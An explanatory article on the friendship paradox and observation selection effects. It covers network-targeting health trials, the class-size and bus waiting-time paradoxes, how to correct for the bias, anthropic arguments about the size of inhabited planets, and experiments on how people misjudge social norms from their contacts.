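The count also depends on the method of analysis. When Airoldi and Christakis accounted for which households had received at least 15 of the 22 visits, friend nomination did better on 93 outcomes, but the average saving fell to 2.9 points. For adoption among households that hadn't been selected, which is the best test of whether anything spread, the saving was about 1.5 points. They report that the benefit was larger when only a small share of households received counseling. Friend nomination seems to have helped only a little in these villages.

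Asking people who is good at spreading information might work better than asking them to name friends. Lee and Jo describe a trial of this question by Banerjee and colleagues in 521 villages in Haryana, India. When the people villagers named received information about childhood immunization, 21% more children got their vaccines than when heads of random households received it.

### Why a health practice isn't a virus

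McMillan and Schaefer (2021), in *Comparing targeting strategies for network-based adolescent drinking interventions*, used data on 4,819 US high-school students to simulate a program against drinking. In three versions, randomly chosen students brought one friend, up to three friends or all of their friends. According to Lee and Jo, all three led to less drinking than having no program, but none did significantly better than choosing every participant at random, whereas choosing the best-connected students did.

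This may be partly because of how the simulated program recruited students. The randomly chosen students also took part, so only some of the places went to friends. Groups of friends also share many contacts. McMillan and Schaefer found that enrolling friends together protected participants well from others' influence, while enrolling well-connected students helped everyone else the most.

More generally, finding well-connected people might not be enough because people may not take up an unfamiliar practice until several of their friends have, whereas one contact can be enough to catch a virus. Suppose a hub has 12 friends, each of whom has three other friends. If the hub has a virus, all 12 can catch it. But if the hub starts adding chlorine to drinking water, and people copy this only once at least a third of their friends do it, none of the 12 will follow, because each sees only one friend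 in four doing it. If two members of a group of five close friends start instead, each of the other three sees two friends in four doing it, and they all join in.

The Mumbai trial offers some evidence of this. Women who hadn't received the information were 1.3 percentage points more likely to redeem a coupon if one of their contacts had received it. The increase was 3.7 points with two informed contacts who didn't know each other and 6.8 points with two who did, although these estimates were too imprecise to show that the differences were real.

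Hsiao and Christakis (2026) argue in *The Influence "Paradox"* that this can make hubs a poor choice of first adopters. They simulated networks of 100 people with an average of seven links each. The ten best-connected people adopted a practice first, and each of the others adopted it only if at least 15% of their contacts had. Everyone ended up adopting it when the links were random, but only slightly more than half did when the same number of links was concentrated on a few people. The arrangement of the links mattered much less when the first ten adopters were chosen at random.

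Hsiao and Christakis then looked at an earlier trial in 32 Honduran villages, reported by Kim, Hwong and colleagues in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change* (2015). The trial introduced chlorine for drinking water and, separately, multivitamins to 5% of villagers, who were either random people, the people with the most ties, or friends of random people. In villages where the best-connected people received chlorine first, fewer people took it up if ties were concentrated on a few villagers. There was no such pattern for multivitamins. More villagers took those up, so they may need less encouragement from others. This fits the theory, but the comparison for each product included only nine villages.

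Hsiao and Christakis's result could count for or against friend nomination, which they didn't test. Friend nomination finds especially well-connected people when degrees vary widely, and starting with hubs did worst in the simulations under that same condition. But friend nomination also spreads the first adopters around the network instead of choosing only the people with the most ties. Kim and colleagues concluded that starting with nominated friends can help a practice spread.

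## What does it teach about judging a population from what one happens to see?

People often judge a population from the part they happen to see, usually without knowing how that part differs from the rest. The friendship paradox is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when the way we observe things makes us more likely to see some cases than others. Here we know how the part we see differs, because someone with ten friends is on ten times as many friend lists as someone with one. That makes it an unusually clear example, since we can calculate the bias exactly and undo it.

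The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes missing part of a population altogether from sampling it unevenly, and treats both as selection effects in *Observation selection theory and cosmological fine–tuning* (2013). A fishing net with wide mesh misses small fish, so a catch of large fish doesn't show that the pond has no small ones. Friend lists miss people without friends and sample everyone else unevenly.

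### Class sizes and buses

Suppose a college has two classes, one with 10 students and one with 90. The average class size is 50. But if we ask all 100 students how big their class is, 10 of them say 10 and 90 of them say 90, for an average of 82. This is the class size paradox, and it follows the same formula as the average over friends. The variance of the class sizes is 1,600, and 50 + 1,600/50 = 82.

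Both averages are correct, but they measure different things. The college needs the 50 to decide how many teachers to hire, while the 82 describes what students experience. Feld makes a similar point about traffic: it may not matter much that a road is usually empty if most drivers use it at rush hour. He also describes a conflict of interest. If the college moved 40 students to make two classes of 50, the students' average would fall from 82 to 50, but the two teachers' average would stay at 50.

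Lee and Jo note that the inspection paradox, the general form of this effect, also applies to waiting times. Suppose the gaps between buses alternate between 5 and 15 minutes. The average gap is 10 minutes, but passengers who arrive at random wait an average of 6.25 minutes instead of 5, because the long gaps take up 15 of every 20 minutes. Three-quarters of passengers therefore arrive during a long gap and wait 7.5 minutes on average, while the rest wait an average of 2.5 minutes.

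### Undoing the bias

In a footnote, Feld explains how to correct for the bias. Someone with x friends appears x times on the list of everyone's friends, so weighting each appearance by 1/x makes each person on the list count once.

For the eight Marketville girls, the weights of the 20 entries add up to 8. Each entry's degree times its weight is x × 1/x = 1, so the weighted degrees add up to 20. The weighted average is 20/8 = 2.5, which is the true mean.

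One person's friends give a much rougher estimate. Carol's two friends have three friends and one friend, so her estimate is 2/(1/3 + 1) = 1.5. Betty's only friend has four, and weighting a single number doesn't change its average, so her estimate stays at 4. The eight girls' corrected estimates average 2.73, which is closer to the true average of 2.5 than the uncorrected 2.99 but still too high.

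The same weights work for other qualities. In the earlier example of twelve people in which only the two hubs smoke, each of the other ten has three friends, two of whom smoke. Weighting each friend by 1/degree lowers the apparent share of smokers from 67% to 37.5%, no longer a majority but still more than twice the true share of 17%. Pooling all 50 friend reports with the same weights would give the right answer.

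To use the correction, people need to know how many friends their friends have. It also can't bring back people without friends.

### When the gap disappears

The paradox depends on how we choose the observers as well as on how they find their friends. *Friendship paradox disappears under degree biased network sampling* (Roga, 2026) shows that the expected difference between observers' number of friends and their friends' number of friends is zero if we choose observers in proportion to how many friends they have.

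The chance of choosing an observer with x friends is then x/Σx, which gives

observer's expected degree = Σ(x/Σx) × x = Σx²/Σx

friends' expected mean degree = Σ(x/Σx) × (sum of friends' degrees)/x = Σx²/Σx.

In the second line, the x's cancel, and adding up the friends' degrees over everyone gives Σx², as in Feld's proof. For the Marketville girls, both results are 3. Observers can still have more or fewer friends than their friends do, but the differences average to zero.

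One way to choose observers like this is to start with anyone in a connected network, move to one of their friends at random, and repeat. In the long run, the number of visits to each person is proportional to how many friends they have. Roga simulated such walks on a random network of 1,000 people, the karate club network and a Facebook network of 4,039 people. The average gap approached zero in all three.

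Roga concludes that choosing observers in any way other than the walk leads to systematic bias. This seems misleading, because the walk itself gives a biased sample of the population. At Marketville, both the observers and their friends would average 3 friends, when the true mean is 2.5. The two averages would match only because both groups were equally unrepresentative.

### From friend lists to inhabited planets

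Students belong to the classes they describe, but outside observers can face a similar bias. Feld cites the statistician I. J. Good's suggestion that we're more likely to observe galaxies that have more planets. If so, the galaxies we observe are larger on average than galaxies in general.

Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002) is about selection that comes from the observer's own existence. In its introduction, online as *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, Bostrom reserves the term "observation selection effect" for these cases. The friendship paradox wouldn't count in that narrower sense, since ordinary sampling theory is enough to explain it.

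One of Bostrom's examples is that intelligent life evolved on Earth. This doesn't show that it evolves on most similar planets, because even if it's very rare, anyone who wonders how common it is must come from a planet where it evolved. Asking every intelligent species in the universe wouldn't help, because they would all say that it had evolved on their planet.

Bostrom proposes reasoning about such cases with the self-sampling assumption, which is roughly that we should think of ourselves as random members of some suitable group of observers, called a reference class. Under this assumption, finding yourself on a particular planet is a little like drawing a name from a friend list.

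*The Size Distribution of Inhabited Planets* (Simpson, 2015) applies this reasoning to Earth. More than 98% of people live in a country larger than the median country. In the same way, if there are many inhabited planets, most intelligent beings probably live on unusually populous ones. If bigger planets tend to have bigger populations, Earth is probably bigger than most inhabited planets. This is the covariance rule from earlier, with population in place of degree and planet size as the quality.

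Simpson assumed that average population rises in proportion to a planet's surface area. He estimated a 95% chance that a randomly chosen inhabited planet has a radius less than 1.2 times Earth's. This limit ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on how much he assumed inhabited planets vary in size and whether he ruled out very small ones. He also argued that humans are probably small for an intelligent species, because smaller animals usually have larger populations. His median estimate for the body mass of an intelligent species was 314 kg.

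Nobody picked us at random from all intelligent beings, but if someone had, the bias would follow from the same arithmetic as Feld's. Treating ourselves as a random draw is a disputed assumption, whereas we can check how often people appear on friend lists.

LessWrong's *Observation Selection Effect* lists several rivals to it, including the self-indication assumption, which gives a theory twice the weight if it implies twice as many observers. To see how much this can matter, suppose there are ten inhabited planets, and each large one has ten times the population of a small one. Either nine are large and one is small, or one is large and nine are small, and we think the two equally likely. Then we learn that our own planet is large.

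If someone had picked our planet at random from the ten, there would now be a 90% chance that most of the planets are large. Under self-sampling, the chance is only 65%. Large planets would hold 99% of all individuals if there were nine of them, but they would still hold 53% if there were only one, so living on one is weaker evidence that most are large. But self-indication favors nine large planets, because the total population would then be almost five times as large. Using both assumptions brings the chance back to exactly 90%, so we no longer have a reason to correct for population. Simpson's conclusion therefore depends on which assumptions we accept.

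Simpson's argument also depends on the reference class, the set of beings who could have been the observer. Simpson counts only members of species that have spread over most of their planet and can think about other inhabited planets. If ants counted too, it would be surprising to find ourselves human, since ants vastly outnumber us. We don't have to make this choice with friend lists.

The planet-size argument doesn't seem to have received a direct reply, but a later argument of Simpson's has. In *Bayesian evidence for the prevalence of waterworlds* (2016), he considers whether most habitable planets are covered by ocean and we couldn't exist on one of those. If so, we should expect to live on a planet that only just has dry land, and Earth does seem close to that limit. *What to make of the Earth's curiously intermediate land fraction?* (2026) responds that the assumptions behind this model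 are very uncertain. It compares four models of the selection effect, in which observers favor land, ocean, an even mix, or none of these.

### Do people allow for the bias?

Survey evidence suggests that people misjudge how they compare with their friends. *What Makes You Think You're So Popular?* (Zuckerman and Jost, 2001) used a 1995 survey of 636 University of Chicago undergraduates. The students named up to seven fellow students they spent the most time with. They then said whether they had more or fewer friends than those people, and whether they had more or fewer than the typical student.

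Students rated themselves higher when they compared themselves with their friends than with the typical student, although the friendship paradox means they should have rated themselves lower. About 42% said that they had more friends than their friends did, and 16% said that they had fewer. Compared with the typical student, 36% said that they had more and 24% said that they had fewer.

Zuckerman and Jost estimated students' actual popularity by counting how often survey participants named them. By this measure, 54% were less popular than their friends on average, and 39% were more popular. Students with popular friends were no less likely to say they had more friends than those friends did.

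Zuckerman and Jost conclude that most people believe they have more friends than their friends do, but only 42% of the students said so, close to the 39% for whom it seemed to be true. The clearer sign of bias is that so few students said they had fewer friends than their friends did. That comparison is also rough, because many students chose "as many", which could cover small differences, and fewer than a fifth of undergraduates took part in the survey. Wanting to look popular could explain the pattern, but Zuckerman and Jost note that people may also find it easier to remember their own friends than their friends' friends.

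Some people think others have busier social lives than their own. *From Misperception to Social Connection* (Whillans and colleagues, 2017) found that students who believed their peers were more socially connected reported lower well-being and a weaker sense of belonging. But students who thought their peers were moderately more connected tended to make more friends over time.

### How a biased view could change behavior

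In *The Friendship Paradox and Systematic Biases in Perceptions and Social Norms* (2017), the economist Matthew Jackson argues that the friendship paradox can affect what people do as well as how they see themselves. He cites a survey of more than 72,000 students at 130 US colleges. The median student reported having four drinks the last time they went to a party or socialized. More than 70% overestimated the typical figure at their college by at least one drink, and 39% overestimated it by three or more. Some of this gap could come from students underreporting their own drinking.

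The friendship paradox can explain such a misperception only if popular students drink more. Jackson gives two reasons they might. Drinking is partly a social activity, so people with more friends have more reason to do it. And people who enjoy drinking with others may seek out more friends. Other students then see more drinking among their friends than there is in the population. If seeing others drink makes them want to drink more, average drinking rises too. The theory applies to any activity that becomes more attractive when others do more of it, which economists call a strategic complement.

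Jackson also describes an experiment by Kearns and colleagues that shows how much a few hubs can influence a group. Groups of 36 people had to agree on a color within a minute, and each person could see only their contacts' choices. In 27 trials, the hubs were a minority who earned more if the group agreed on one color, while most people preferred the other. The groups reached agreement in 24 of these trials, always on the hubs' color. But participants earned nothing if the group failed to agree, so they had reason to follow the hubs even if they knew most people preferred the other color.

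### An experiment with 320 people

In *The Friendship Paradox*, Charness, Feri, Jackson and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether people mistake their contacts for a fair sample. They assigned 320 people to positions in networks of 20, where each person had between one and four links. In one network layout, people had 2 links on average and their friends had 2.5. In the other, the averages were 2.7 and 3.15.

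In each round, everyone chose a number from 0 to 30. The best choice was halfway between the average choice of the other 19 people and a personal target, which was 0, 10, 20 or 30 for people with one, two, three or four links. That choice earned 30 points, and people lost a point for each unit they were away from it. People with more links therefore had reason to choose higher numbers, so anyone who assumed their contacts were typical would usually choose too high a number.

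Half of the participants saw only their direct contacts' previous choices (local information), and the other half saw everyone's (full information). Both groups had a map of the whole network and knew how the targets worked, so people with local information could have corrected for the bias. For example, if someone with two links saw that their contacts' choices averaged 18, but worked out from the map that the overall average was probably about 13, their best choice would be 11.5, not 14.

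The experiment had three phases of ten rounds each. In the second phase, half of the participants moved to a position with a different number of links, and in the third they moved back. The table gives the average choices in the first and third phases, with the two layouts combined.

| Number of links | Local, rounds 1–10 | Full, rounds 1–10 | Local, rounds 21–30 | Full, rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
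| 1 | 8.71 | 7.46 | 8.82 | 7.02 |
| 2 | 13.77 | 12.05 | 13.37 | 11.83 |
| 3 | 18.23 | 16.55 | 18.64 | 16.92 |
| 4 | 23.09 | 21.25 | 23.57 | 22.05 |

People with local information chose numbers 1.2 to 1.9 higher on average. They also chose higher numbers in the second phase, however many links they had. Only six of the twelve comparisons across the three phases were significant at the 5% level, even with one-sided tests, but there were only eight independent sessions for each type of information. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance because its direction was consistent.

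Charness and colleagues also compared people's choices with the best choices under different beliefs. In the first phase, people with local information chose, on average, 0.12 below the best response to their contacts' average. They chose 0.97 above the best response to a corrected estimate, which assumed that people they couldn't see behaved like contacts with the same number of links. So on average they treated their contacts as typical of the whole group. Their choices also varied more than those of people with full information, as expected if people with different contacts formed different impressions of the group.

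Changing positions had no clear lasting effect, though it could have taught people that their contacts weren't typical. Those who moved were 1.15 above the corrected best response in the first phase, 0.88 in the second and 0.98 in the third. None of these changes was statistically significant. People who stayed put, some of whom had new neighbors in the second phase, didn't improve either.

People also seem to have earned fewer points because of the bias. In the third phase, participants earned an average of 26.9 to 28.5 points per round with local information, depending on the number of links, and 29.0 to 29.3 with full information. The friendship paradox doesn't account for all of this difference, because even someone who corrected for it perfectly couldn't know exactly what the people they didn't see were choosing.

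Participants who scored higher on a short test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers tended to choose closer to the corrected best response. The network also seems to matter. The researchers' earlier experiment used a simple network of nine people, three with four links and six with one. The difference between local and full information was small and not statistically significant, and many participants seemed to be trying to correct for the bias. But when participants didn't know the network's structure or how others earned points, those with four links chose significantly higher numbers than with full information.

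People may therefore be able to correct for the bias when the network is simple enough. With 20 people and 90 seconds per round, participants might have realized that their contacts weren't typical but found the correction too hard to work out.

The experiment also tests only part of Jackson's theory. The rules gave people with more links higher targets, so the results can't show whether popular people drink or smoke more, or why. Charness and colleagues expect people to correct for the bias even less in everyday life, where networks are larger and people know less about them. This is plausible, but people outside the laboratory can also learn what others do from sources besides their friends, such as published surveys.
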